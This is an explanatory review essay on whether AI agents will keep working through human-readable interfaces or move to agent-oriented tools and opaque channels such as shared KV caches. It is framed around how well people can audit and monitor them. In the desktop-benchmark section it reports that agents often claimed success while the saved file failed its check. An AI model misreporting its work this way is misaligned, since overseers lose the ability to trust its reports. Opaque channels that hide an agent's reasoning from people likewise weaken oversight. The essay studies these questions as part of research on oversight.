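# Will AI systems work through interfaces that people can read? Human-designed tools and AI-native alternatives

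## What the question asks

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that it can operate. Given a spreadsheet with an error, a chatbot describes the correction, while an agent opens the file, makes the change and checks the result. People designed nearly all the software that agents work on for other people to use. A graphical user interface (GUI) suits someone who looks at a screen, clicks and types. A command line suits someone who types short commands and reads text back, and a general-purpose command line is called a shell. A software library suits a programmer, who calls its named operations from code. The set of operations that a piece of software offers to other programs is its application programming interface (API). Each of these interfaces consists of the actions a system can take and the form in which it sees the results.

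Capable AI systems may keep working through interfaces that people can read. They may also move to tools that developers build for agents, or to forms of information that no person can read. The difference matters for oversight. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) links the safety of advanced systems to the ability to audit models before deployment, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. All three are easier when people can read the record.

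### How a language model operates software

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software turns the user's request, some standing instructions and a description of the available tools into a sequence of integers, each representing one token. The model produces more integers, and software turns those back into text. The text is either an answer to the user or a tool call, a structured request to run one operation outside the model.

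The model only writes the tool call. A surrounding program, often called a harness, carries it out, adds the output to the text so far and sends all of it back to the model. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model calls a tool named "shell" with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file, and the harness includes the printed contents in what the model reads next. The loop can run for hundreds of calls on one request, and it ends when the model writes an answer instead of another call.

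### Changing the title of a slide

Suppose a user wants the first slide of a PowerPoint file, `deck.pptx`, to have the title "New Title". An agent can make this change on the screen. It receives a screenshot, finds the title in the picture and writes a tool call that clicks at a pair of coordinates. After another screenshot, it selects the old words and types the new ones. This method is slow. *PPT-Eval* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tests it in the web version of PowerPoint. The easy tasks, such as centring a title, typically take a person at most five steps or a minute, but Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, averaged about 17 steps on them. The method has become simpler, though. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) describes how screen-using agents two years earlier relied on marks drawn over the screenshot or on a separate model to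 locate targets, whereas current models write the coordinates as ordinary text.

A programmer would sooner call a library. With python-pptx, a library for the programming language Python, the job takes three lines once the library is loaded, adapted here from python-pptx's *Getting Started*:

```
prs = Presentation("deck.pptx")
prs.slides[0].shapes.title.text = "New Title"
prs.save("deck.pptx")
```

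The code finds the title by its role in the document, wherever it sits on the slide, and doesn't use a picture. Microsoft's *Shapes.Title property (PowerPoint)* documents a very similar line in PowerPoint's own scripting language.

Then there are commands written with agents in mind. OfficeCLI, a tool from the developer iOfficeAI, needs one:

```
officecli set deck.pptx /slide[1]/shape[1] --prop text="New Title"
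```

The path refers to the first shape on the first slide, so the agent has to know that this shape is the title. Other commands can return a document's contents, or a list of its formatting problems, as structured text that a program can parse.

An agent can also skip all of these and edit the file directly. Microsoft's *Structure of a PresentationML Document* explains that a PowerPoint file is a compressed package in which each slide has its own file in XML, a text format built from nested tags. To change a title, the agent unpacks the package, finds the shape tagged as a title, replaces its text and repacks the files. A person can't read the compressed package, but a patient reader can follow the XML of an unpacked slide. *PPTArena* (Ofengenden, Man and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that switches between library calls and direct XML edits. Editing the XML gives the agent exact control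 over fonts, positions and deck-wide master layouts, and it validates its edits afterwards.

Handing over an internal vector takes two models. Suppose one model has read the deck and the user's notes and chosen a title, and a second model is to make the edit. Instead of a sentence, the first model could send its key-value cache (KV cache), a set of vectors (lists of numbers) that a model builds as it reads and consults as it writes. For each layer *l* of the network, the cache holds keys, *K*<sup>(*l*)</sup>, which determine how much a later token draws on each earlier one, and values, *V*<sup>(*l*)</sup>, which hold what the later token draws. *KVMARK* (2026) describes how, if both models have the same architecture, the arrays fit and the second model continues as though it had computed them itself.

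The receiving model still has to change the slide by clicking, calling the library, running the command or editing the file, like any other agent. A vector can replace a message between models, but an ordinary application has no operation that accepts one.

The ways of editing also differ in the feedback they give. A new title may be too long for its box, which a screenshot would show but a program that only rewrites text would miss. *EditPPT* (2026) replayed recorded PowerPoint edits on other platforms without using a model. A file-level editor reproduced most of the edits to shapes, and Google Slides reproduced about three quarters, but only PowerPoint measured the text as it appears on the slide. The ways of editing also differ in which edits they handle well. The agent that Gandhi and colleagues ran through files and code struggled to insert a SmartArt diagram, but at least one screen-using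 agent completed that task.

### Four places where legibility can be lost

Something is human-legible if a competent person can read and check it without special analysis tools. In the slide example, such a person might want to read the actions the system takes, the things it makes, its internal states, and its messages to other AI systems.

A person can read the agent's actions in all four methods that touch the slide, but some take more effort than others. A list of click coordinates means little without the screenshots beside it, while a shell command records the action by itself. *Terminal Is All You Need* (De Masi, 2026) emphasizes that a terminal shows the agent's actions, explanations and requests for approval in the same stream of text, whereas a person watching clicks can see them happen but cannot easily inspect or repeat them. The paper also warns that a raw API can suit an agent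 well and still be opaque to the person supervising it. Legibility therefore depends on who counts as a competent reader, since the three lines of Python are clear to a programmer but may be useless to the person whose slide it is.

The things a system makes need to be checked separately from the interface it works through. If an agent changes the title of one slide, it produces a slide that anyone can look at. To retitle two hundred decks, it will more likely write a script, which also needs checking. The agent might write that script through ordinary commands and still leave code that nobody can follow.

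A model's internal states are vectors in every method. A model that clicks through PowerPoint is as opaque inside as one that passes its cache to another model, so internal opacity does not by itself show that a system has moved away from human tools. Many models write out their reasoning in words before they act, but how readable it is depends on training. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that legibility today is largely a by-product of how developers train models after the initial stage, and seldom an explicit aim. Training for efficiency, for instance, has left some models with very condensed reasoning.

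The cache transfer changes the messages that models exchange. Passing internal states instead of words, either between models or between steps of one model, is called latent communication. It remains mostly a research technique. According to *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026), agents in deployed multi-agent systems exchange only natural-language text, because text is the one representation that all models share.

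Within a single task, people may be able to read what a system did but not why. If the planning model sends its cache and the editing model then runs the OfficeCLI command, people can read the command in the log and see the correct title in the deck, but the reason for choosing that title never appeared in words. Codex, a product already in use, is a milder case. Its shell commands are plain text, but when a conversation grows too long, a service replaces it with a shorter list that includes an encrypted item. According to Bolin, this item preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the earlier conversation. The user cannot read it. Unlike with a vector, whoever holds the key can decrypt the item, but the result may or may not be words.

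### Learning by trial, and searching for programs

Language models first learn by predicting the next token in very large amounts of text, most of it written by people. Much of their later skill with tools comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. For the slide, an automatic check could open the saved deck and compare the title with the one the user wanted. Aggarwal and Welleck attribute much of the recent progress in screen use to environments like this, where software generates the tasks and verifies the outcomes. If the check covers only the saved deck, an edit that produces the right title earns the same reward whether its steps are easy or hard to follow.

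Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning for games in which a system plays against versions of itself and is rewarded for winning. It doesn't require records of human games, so a system trained this way from scratch learns its strategy from the rules and its own practice.

Program synthesis means automatically producing programs that meet a specification or score well on a test. A specification might be "put every slide title in capitals and change nothing else". A synthesis system generates candidate programs, runs them on sample decks and keeps those that pass. Older systems search through combinations of a few basic operations, while newer ones have a language model write and revise the candidates. The resulting program may be one that a person would have written, or it may be correct but very hard to explain.

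### Two meanings of "AI-native"

Writers on agents use "AI-native", "agent-native" and similar terms for anything designed for AI systems first. The terms run together two very different things.

One kind of AI-native interface is the agent-oriented interface, which is designed for agents but which people can still read. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) use "AI-native" in this sense in *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces*. Their agent interface has structured inputs, explicit meanings and predictable execution. They recommend explicit names for operations and stated types for inputs, which is also good practice for human programmers. In *CLI-Anything*, Yang, Fan and Huang (2026) argue for "agent-native" computer use and choose command lines, partly because these are also familiar to people. *LUMOS* (2026) builds its machine-readable layer from the accessibility labels that operating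 systems already keep, and leaves the human screen in place.

The slide example shows how close such tools stay to human practice. Evotec's *Set-OfficePowerPointSlideTitle* documents a command for PowerShell, a general-purpose shell, that takes a slide and a new title. Anyone who can read that command can read the OfficeCLI one, although the agent's version is, if anything, a little more cryptic because it uses numbered shapes.

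"AI-native" can also refer to an opaque representation, which a machine can use but people cannot read directly. The KV cache is the standard example. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) gives the reason for sending one instead of a text message, which takes time to generate and may leave out useful detail. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a review of latent communication, counts an exchange as latent only if it includes a continuous internal representation or a reusable state of the computation, and affects the receiver without a full round trip through text. Two agents that exchange terse structured records fall outside that definition, even if people would find the records unpleasant to read, and so does OfficeCLI. If every application had an agent-oriented command line, software would be AI-native in one sense but no less legible to people.

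### What systems would do, and what people will build

Predictions about AI and human interfaces often mix two questions. One is whether AI systems, given a goal, freedom over the means and enough training, would settle on shells and Python or on something else. The other is what people will choose to build, buy and permit.

The answers could differ. Agents might do best with vectors while companies insist on text, because auditors need it or because models from different makers can share it. Or companies might spend years building special agent tools that capable models turn out not to need. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats the question as one of design. It studies agents that share the screen with people, so that people can supervise and step in, and compares this approach with "automation-native" software built for machines from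 the start.

The questions are also connected, since people write the objective that a system optimises. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility* suggests rewarding legibility alongside correctness. A system trained on both might settle on readable methods, but the reward would explain that result as much as the system itself would.

General arguments can identify pressures, such as the effort of putting everything into words or the amount of human code that models learn from, but they can't establish which is stronger. Experiments that change only the interface can measure how much it matters to a given model. *A Decade in a Day* (Wu, Tao and Guo, 2026) keeps the agent, the tasks and the checking scripts fixed and varies only the release of the application. Few comparisons isolate the interface this well. Gandhi and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 completed 45% of their slide tasks through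 the screen and 62% through files and code, but the agent working on files was also told to check its output and retry, so the interface may not account for the whole difference.

Game-playing systems come closest to optimisation without human examples. They can show what a network represents when nobody rewards readability, although people still wrote the rules and fixed the list of legal moves. Programs and proofs found by AI can show whether strong results stay readable in human notation. Languages designed for AI can show whether a new notation helps models enough to outweigh its unfamiliarity. Experiments in which models exchange internal states can show whether vectors carry information that words lose, but only if they test the message itself. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* points to an audit in which agents could appear to communicate while the channel carried little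 information. Tools in everyday use are the most direct evidence of what people choose to build, but they are weaker evidence of what systems would find for themselves, because an agent may use a shell only because a developer gave it one.

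## Arguments for and against a move away from human interfaces

Language models learn mostly from human text and code, so their training data includes many shell commands and Python programs, but perhaps no examples of a newly invented notation. If models work best in forms that are common in their training data, capable ones will keep using shells and common programming languages. De Masi makes a version of this argument in presenting the terminal as a medium that agents and people can share. Terminals and language models both work in text, so a model's output can serve as a command without the model having to interpret an image.

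This argument better explains why agents would use text than why they would use the tools people have now. De Masi cites a comparison on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, in which agents with a specially designed text interface beat agents with the default Linux shell by 10.7 percentage points. Developers can also make the next model familiar with a new command by documenting it, generating practice tasks and training the model on them.

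One practical argument for keeping human interfaces is that existing software is expensive to replace. A company keeps its accounts and slides in applications designed for people, and replacing one means reproducing its behaviour, moving the data and retraining the staff. But a company can keep the software and change how agents access it. LUMOS, for example, builds a machine-readable layer from accessibility labels. The argument also weakens as AI systems get better at rewriting software, because replacement becomes less expensive.

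People also want to check what agents do, and they may refuse tools that make this hard. According to De Masi, the terminal makes checking easy because its prompt shows whose turn it is. The agent proposes a plan, and the user can approve it, edit it or redirect the work before anything happens. Terminal users used to have to remember commands, but an agent that accepts plain requests removes most of that burden.

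De Masi draws mainly on software development, where many users can read code, and accepts that visual and spatial work needs more than text. The paper proposes an experiment in which people oversee the same task through either a readable text stream or a replay of screen actions. The experiment would measure how well they judge the agent and when they step in. Without such results, the benefit to the person checking is plausible but unmeasured. Someone with two hundred retitled decks may also check only the finished slides, which would require the slides to be readable but not the agent's method of producing them.

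### Shared standards: Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in blog posts whether a single AI could improve itself fast enough to outgrow everyone else. They disagreed partly over whether AI systems would share what they learn. In *Shared AI Wins*, Hanson (2008) argued that new technologies start out in many styles and then converge, as people find out what works and as the advantages of a large network make the popular approach hard to displace. Groups with common standards can build on one another's improvements, so a developer who starts from scratch seldom beats them. On this view, an interface that thousands of tools already accept has an advantage that a better but isolated one may never overcome.

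Yudkowsky's *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, published three days earlier, makes the opposing case. It argues that if two AIs with identical source code each see an apple for the first time, form a concept of it and build further learning on that concept, their thoughts are then "effectively written in a different language". Different architectures make translation harder still. As computing gets cheaper, copying the raw data and learning everything again becomes easier than importing what another system has learned. Yudkowsky allows for an exception where designers deliberately build similar systems to trade with one another, and doubts that the difficulty of translation would stop superintelligences in the long run.

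Later developments partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Laboratories still train their own models on overlapping text, much as Yudkowsky described, and the cache transfer in the slide example works most simply between models of the same architecture, which is close to the exception. Hanson called the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture "pure fantasy". That dismissal looks much weaker now that models have learned so much from lightly processed text. But the text is human content, and Hanson also said that an AI would have to inherit large parts of what people know.

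Both arguments favour text as long as different systems have only text in common, but neither is about whether people can read what the systems share. If a few architectures came to dominate, their makers could agree on a standard format for vectors. The lock-in that Hanson described would then keep that format in place just as well, even though people couldn't read it.

### Human limits and the narrowness of text

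People who argue for moving away from human interfaces often point out that these interfaces are designed around human limits. Menus and icons save people from having to recall commands, and windows divide work into amounts that a person can take in. An agent that can recall thousands of commands doesn't need the menus, so an interface without them should suit it better. The mismatch between screens and language models is measurable, but part of De Masi's evidence for it comes from 2024 models, and models have become considerably better at using screens since then.

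But agents have limits too. They can read only so much at once, they cost money for every token, and they sometimes get option names wrong. Clear names, helpful error messages and an undo command help with all of these problems, for both agents and people. Dropping the features that only serve human vision may simply move an agent from a graphical interface to the shell, which is also a human interface.

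Text itself may be the bottleneck when AI systems communicate. One token carries a few bits of information, while a model's internal state holds thousands of numbers, so systems that exchange words must discard most of what they have computed. Exchanging vectors instead would help only if the discarded information is useful. It might be useful for a half-finished analysis of a long document, but probably not for a slide title, which is already text.

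### Drexler's language for machines

In *Language for Intelligent Machines* (2021), K. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes that AI systems write knowledge down in quasilinguistic neural representations (QNRs), which could be a richer medium than human language. In a sentence, words carry meanings and syntax shows how they relate. A QNR replaces each word with an embedding, a vector that a neural network has learned to associate with something, and replaces the syntax with a graph, a set of nodes joined by links. Roughly, a QNR is a directed graph with nodes *V* and links *E*, together with a function *x*: *V* → ℝ<sup>*d*</sup> that gives every node a list of *d* numbers.

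In the instruction "Move the chart below the picture and make it smaller", "it" could mean the chart or the picture. A QNR could avoid this ambiguity by linking both the moving and the shrinking to a single node for the chart. The vector at that node could also describe the chart's appearance in more detail than a phrase would.

Drexler argues that such a medium can be strictly more expressive than natural language. A vector can represent any word, as well as things that have no word, and a graph can represent the syntax of any sentence, as well as structures that no sentence has. Drexler's full 175-page report, *QNRs* (2021), argues for the stronger claim that QNRs would do much better in practice. One reason is that networks learn through small numerical adjustments, which work on vectors but not on a fixed list of words. Systems could translate existing text into QNRs, compare and correct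 the results, find entries by the similarity of their vectors, and translate them back when a person asks.

Drexler thinks QNR systems could be more interpretable than today's "opaque, error-prone" models. A language model spreads its knowledge across billions of weights, whereas a QNR store would hold it in separate items with explicit links, so the meaning of one part would depend less on distant parts. An auditor could at least find the entry on a given subject.

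Reading the entry is harder, and the two advantages conflict. If a QNR expresses roughly what a sentence could, a person can read the translation but gains little over ordinary text. The translation loses anything in the vectors that words cannot express. A network trained only to perform well might also put most of the content in the vectors, leaving a graph from which a person could learn little. QNRs are therefore opaque representations with some readable structure, and it is an empirical question whether the structure or the vectors would carry the important information. Drexler sees no sharp line between QNRs and representations already in use, which makes the proposal realistic but hard to test as a whole.

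### When training rewards only results

If the score in reinforcement learning does not measure readability, and unreadable methods sometimes work better, enough training should produce them. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect agents to reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from experience rather than human data. In a passage quoted in TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), they call it "highly unlikely" that human language is the optimal medium for general computation. They expect that more efficient kinds of thought use "non-human languages", which a self-learning system could in principle discover.

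Their claim is about thinking, and it only partly applies to tools. Training can change how an agent reasons, but the agent still can't give a spreadsheet program a command that the program doesn't accept. Long practice in a shell therefore produces an agent that is good with shells. It might still use the shell in ways no person would, chaining together so many commands that the record is nearly unreadable. Developers can include readability in the score, but this would lower performance somewhat if the unreadable methods are better.

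### Do capable systems arrive at the same concepts?

How often unreadable methods are better depends on whether the structure of a task determines which abstractions are useful. If it does, a well-designed human library should help any competent user, and a system that learned alone might reinvent much of it. AI alignment researchers discuss a general form of this claim as the natural abstractions hypothesis, the idea that the basic features of the world lead almost any learner to similar concepts.

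The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that the answer depends on the type of concept. It predicts that advanced systems will keep roughly human concepts of dogs and tables, because there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people use. It predicts new concepts in physics and mathematics, where people keep replacing their own with more useful ones. Other concepts depend on a particular activity, as the pawn depends on chess, and a system may create many such concepts for activities that people have never thought about. Most concepts in office software are of this last type. Slides and invoices exist because of human practices, and an agent that works for people needs them as long as those practices last.

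*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different architectures, goals and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It suggests three causes: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

Their main measure compares neighbours. Given *m* pictures with captions, a vision model places each picture near others that it represents similarly, and a language model does the same with the captions. For each pair *i*, let *N*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) and *N*<sub>B</sub>(*i*) be the *k* nearest neighbours in the two models. The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

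overlap = (1/*mk*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*N*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) ∩ *N*<sub>B</sub>(*i*)|

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones were more alike. Better language models also agreed more with vision models, but the agreement between vision and language reached only 0.16 out of 1. That is well above the roughly 0.01 expected by chance with 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, but it means the models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten.

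Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that network size can inflate scores of how similar two models' representations are. Some measures rise with the width of a network even when the data are unrelated, and searching for the best-matching pair of layers gives deeper networks more chances of a high score. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs many times and counting the similarity typical of shuffled data as zero. After the correction, the correlation between language ability and centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among all items at once, fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation with neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are near one another, but not on the distances between them.

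That conclusion is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that the correction itself can remove the trend when applied to the best score over all layers. When they compared only the middle or last layers, larger language models still scored higher on corrected CKA, so they regard global convergence as an open question. They also point out that the original claim implies agreement on all distances, while its evidence came from a much weaker test. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the hypothesis until its supporters specify what they are comparing and what counts as the same. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models converge to.

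Models that represent a problem in similar ways may still solve it differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems, using centered kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how similar their internal representations were. Average CKA between models was 0.875 before the layer at which a simple classifier could first tell whether a model would answer correctly, and 0.274 after it. The absolute figures should be treated with caution, because untrained models scored higher than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612), which suggests that CKA partly reflects architecture. The drop is still large, and 89 of the 91 pairs showed a gap of more than 0.40.

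Convergence could support either side of the argument about interfaces. If models do come to share a geometry, translating between their vectors becomes easier, and so does communicating without words. Agreement among models also does not make them legible to people. Two networks may both place a photograph of a beagle near one of a spaniel without anyone knowing what a single number in either vector means. The hypothesis supports the case for human-like concepts only if people share the geometry too. There is some evidence that they do for perception, since Huh and colleagues reproduced a finding that distances between colours in language models resemble the distances people perceive.

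Researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and performance, which could push models towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Special-purpose systems may find efficient shortcuts and never converge on the same representations. AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games, is therefore a better test of independent discovery than another model trained on the internet.

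### When a new interface pays

Even experienced computer users often stay with the mouse when keyboard shortcuts would be faster. De Masi cites research in which they settled for a method that was good enough, because learning the better one took effort. Developers of agents face a similar choice. A new interface pays when

(number of uses) × (saving per use) > cost of building it + cost of teaching it to models + cost of checking its results

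Here is an example with invented numbers. An agent that edits slide decks through the screen costs a company $0.50 per deck, and a special command would reduce this to $0.10. The company spends $6,000 on building the command, $2,000 on teaching models to use it and $4,000 on having people check its results. At a saving of $0.40 per deck, the company recovers the $12,000 total after 30,000 decks.

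If AI labour becomes ten times cheaper, the combined cost of building and teaching falls from $8,000 to $800. But the agent that clicks through the old screen also becomes ten times cheaper, so the new command saves only $0.04 per deck. If people still do the checking for $4,000, the company needs 120,000 decks to recover its $4,800, four times as many as before. If AI systems can do the checking for $400, the threshold returns to 30,000. If the new command mainly saves something that has not become cheaper, such as a customer's waiting time, the saving might still be worth $0.40 per deck, and 12,000 decks would be enough even with human checkers. Cheaper agents will probably also edit more decks, which makes any threshold easier to reach.

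Each person has to learn an interface separately, whereas a developer can train one model to use it and copy that model to every user. The developer has to repeat the training for the next model, however, and instructions placed in the prompt use up tokens each time they are included.

People may also have to check the output every time an interface is used. If an interface saves $0.40 per deck but someone has to spend $0.50 verifying each one, it loses $0.10 per deck, however many decks it makes. Yudkowsky described the same problem for human workers among much faster AIs, where training, monitoring and checking an unreliable person can cost more than that person's work is worth. Opaque representations would have this recurring expense until people trusted an automatic check. Readable agent-oriented commands mostly avoid it, so they should spread sooner.

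### What the arguments predict

In *Test Near, Apply Far*, another post from the 2008 exchange, Hanson warned against theories about the distant future that have not first proved useful on nearby cases. All of these arguments have consequences for existing systems.

| Argument | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Models know human text and code | Models stay worse at a new notation even after practice | A short manual or a little training closes the gap |
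| The software already exists | Developers add layers to old applications | Companies have AI rewrite the applications for agents |
| People want to check | Buyers give up some performance for readable logs | Users switch off approvals and look only at results |
| Standards let systems combine | Competing makers adopt the same few formats | Private formats thrive |
| Human interfaces compensate for human limits | Agent-oriented interfaces win on identical tasks, even with the strongest models | The advantage fades as models improve |
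| Text is too narrow | Vectors beat text at equal cost, and irrelevant vectors remove the gain | Text does as well, or irrelevant vectors help just as much |
| Training favours whatever works | Systems without human examples find strong methods that experts cannot explain | Such systems mostly rediscover human methods |
| Good abstractions follow the task | Independent systems arrive at concepts people already use | They succeed with concepts people cannot learn |
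| New interfaces must pay for themselves | New interfaces appear first in frequent, easily checked work | They spread just as fast in rare or hard-to-check work |

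## Experiments with desktop software: the same task through different interfaces

If human interfaces mainly compensate for human limits, an agent should do better with an interface designed for agents, even when the task and the model stay the same. Desktop software is well suited to testing this because a script can check the file that the agent saved, whether the agent clicked, wrote code or typed commands.

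### Old and new releases of the same program

Developers keep changing a program's interface while its main functions stay much the same. Wu and colleagues treated these changes as a natural experiment. They built DeskIF-Bench, a set of 255 tasks in six desktop programs: LibreOffice Writer (word processing), LibreOffice Impress (slides), Inkscape (vector drawings), Blender (3D scenes), FreeCAD (engineering parts) and QGIS (maps). They took 102 tasks from earlier benchmarks and had an AI agent write the other 153 based on tutorials and user discussions.

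The researchers tested four releases of each program and kept everything else the same, including the starting files and the time limit. They also dropped any task that was impossible in at least one of the releases, so that a newer release could not do better just because it had a function that an older one lacked.

The agents in this study wrote code using each program's native library, without seeing a screen. Wu and colleagues ran two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts passed.

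The newest release beat the oldest with both models on all six programs. On QGIS, Haiku rose from 33% to 65% and DeepSeek from 41% to 69%. On Impress, Haiku gained 19 points and DeepSeek gained 18.

In one QGIS task, the agent had to colour a map of countries by GDP, in bands of equal width. With release 3.10, it had to calculate eleven bands and assemble the object that draws them through a long chain of poorly documented calls. It failed after 33 turns and 662,000 input tokens. Release 3.44 has an operation, `QgsClassificationFixedInterval`, that takes the width of one band and generates them all. With this release, the same agent finished in 11 turns with 36,000 tokens. The developers made both releases for people, and the operation helps programmers who make maps in the same way.

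Wu and colleagues identify three properties of a good interface from the records of the agents' work. The first, *discoverability*, means that an agent can find the available operations in the running program and tell from their descriptions how to call them. In FreeCAD 0.21, reusable dimensions had to be stored in named spreadsheet cells. Release 1.0 has a dedicated object for them, so an agent sees them at once when it lists the objects in a model. In QGIS, the average function description grew by 20% between the oldest release and the newest.

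*Granularity* means that a single operation does what users commonly want. When the QGIS toolbox grew from 272 operations to 440, Haiku's average number of library calls per task fell from 30.4 to 21.2. In Inkscape, a new object for multi-page documents cut one export task from 101 turns to 30.

*Observability* means that an agent can read a result at the same level at which it made the change. Newer releases did not improve observability. QGIS has a call that sets the angle of a fill symbol but none that returns it, so an agent has to search the symbol's individual layers for the angle. Wu and colleagues found 581 runs in which the agent reported success but the saved file failed the check. In 153 of these, the agent had checked something but had not independently read the file back. In most of the others, the agent had independently read the file back, so better reading commands would not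 have prevented every false report.

The gains are clearer than the explanation for them. If discoverability and granularity were behind the gains, agents should search less and make fewer calls in newer releases. On QGIS, DeepSeek searched about 31% less but made slightly more calls per task, while Haiku made 30% fewer calls but searched just as much. On Writer, DeepSeek searched 28% more and still solved more tasks. These counts cover only tasks that a model solved in all four releases, so they leave out the tasks that a new release made solvable. Part of the gains may also come from factors other than the interface, such as bug fixes and the amount of code for each version in the models' training data.

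### Building commands from a running program

Wu and colleagues then built ANIS, a system that generates an agent-oriented interface for a program that is already installed. It first makes small commands, called atomic commands:

1. ANIS collects candidate operations from the running program. It takes the operations that the program has registered, inspects the program's objects for methods and changeable properties, and goes through the menus.
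2. It tries the candidates out and keeps those that make a lasting change to the file or return information about it.
3. A language model writes a command for each one, using the parameters, types and defaults that the running program returns. ANIS runs the command, saves the file and reopens it, and keeps the command only if the effect is still there.
4. For each property that a command can change, ANIS looks for a way to read the same property and adds a command for that too.
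5. It groups the commands by the objects they act on and shows short summaries before full descriptions, because an agent would struggle to search a flat list of thousands.

Once agents are using the atomic commands, ANIS adds goal-level commands that combine several of them. It looks for sequences that recur in at least three requests and uses a model to check whether those requests shared a goal. If they did, ANIS turns the details that varied between them into inputs, then tests the new command on a clean copy of the file before releasing it. In QGIS, one command creates a page for printing and adds the map, legend, scale bar and title, which otherwise takes five operations.

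Generating the interface took between 17 and 36 hours per program, using Claude Opus 4.8. Wu and colleagues tested it on 368 tasks in eight programs. Two of these, the spreadsheet program Calc and the image editor GIMP, had played no part in the development of ANIS. The comparison also included CLI-Anything, the system from Yang and colleagues for giving existing software a command line. With DeepSeek as the agent, the results were:

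| Interface | All tasks | QGIS | FreeCAD | Blender | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native library | 68.5% | 68.5% | 96.8% | 54.3% | 84,400 |
| CLI-Anything | 17.4% | 13.0% | 45.2% | 8.6% | 67,000 |
| ANIS, atomic commands | 72.3% | 77.8% | 77.4% | 45.7% | 22,600 |
| ANIS with goal-level commands | 74.5% | 81.5% | 77.4% | 51.4% | 21,200 |

The atomic commands solved about 14 more tasks than the native library, and the goal-level commands added about eight more. The saving in tokens was much larger, at about 73%. Haiku also solved more tasks at each step, rising from 61.4% to 64.9% and then 67.4%. The gain from goal-level commands is less certain, because ANIS derived them from earlier runs on the same tasks. On 110 tasks that Wu and colleagues kept aside for testing, goal-level commands raised the number solved from 64 to 67.

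The native library still did better than ANIS on FreeCAD and Blender. Many FreeCAD operations work only if the right sketches are already linked together, and many Blender operations depend on which objects the user has selected and which editing mode is on. ANIS discards an operation if it can't reproduce these conditions during its tests, so some useful operations never become commands. This explains only part of the gap on FreeCAD, where DeepSeek failed seven of the 31 tasks with ANIS and only two of those failures involved a missing command.

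Wu and colleagues also told the agent not to use commands that read the file's state, but left all the editing commands available. Success fell from 72.3% to 60.3%. It dropped by 30 points in Calc and almost 20 in Writer, but did not drop in GIMP, Impress or Inkscape. In a Blender task, the agent had to turn a chair to face a table. When it could read the scene, it looked up the chair's direction first, and passed. Without that information, it turned the chair by 180 degrees and received a message that the command had succeeded, but the chair's direction was 90 degrees off. Reading the file therefore helps an agent plan an edit as well as check it.

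The largest limitation is that Haiku and DeepSeek V4 Flash are small, inexpensive models. Using a stronger model made more difference than changing the interface. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 77.4% of the tasks through the native library, more than either small model solved with ANIS. Wu and colleagues did not test Opus with the ANIS commands, so it is unclear whether a strong model would solve more tasks with them or only use fewer tokens.

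### Screens against commands on 440 tasks

CLI-Anything is a written procedure, with supporting code, for building a command-line tool on top of a graphical program. The builder first finds the program's underlying engine, its data format, and the calls that correspond to menu actions. The tool has commands for the things people work on in that program, such as layers, pages, or video clips. It saves the session, supports undo, and returns results as structured text. It has to run the real program to produce the final output, rather than imitate the program. The GIMP tool, for example, gives an error if GIMP has not produced the expected file.

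Yang and colleagues argue that if a script can check a slide deck by reading the file, a script can usually build the deck by writing the file, so there is little reason to build it by clicking. They accept that an agent still needs the screen when a program hides its state, or when the result is visible only as pixels.

In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used these tools to compare agents using the screen with agents using the command line on 440 tasks in 18 programs. They started from *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark of desktop tasks with automatic checks, and rewrote its instructions to describe the desired result but not the clicks needed to reach it. Screen agents could only look at screenshots, click, drag, scroll and type. Command-line agents could read files through the shell, but could change them only through the CLI-Anything tools or application commands that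 those tools recommend.

The best screen agent, using GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks, and the best command-line agent, using the newer GPT-5.5, passed 48.2%. The difference was larger when both agents used the same model. GPT-5.4 passed 24.3% through commands, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 55.9% through the screen but 24.3% through commands. The command line was much faster, however. The GPT-5.5 agent averaged 188 seconds per task, against 456 for the best screen agent.

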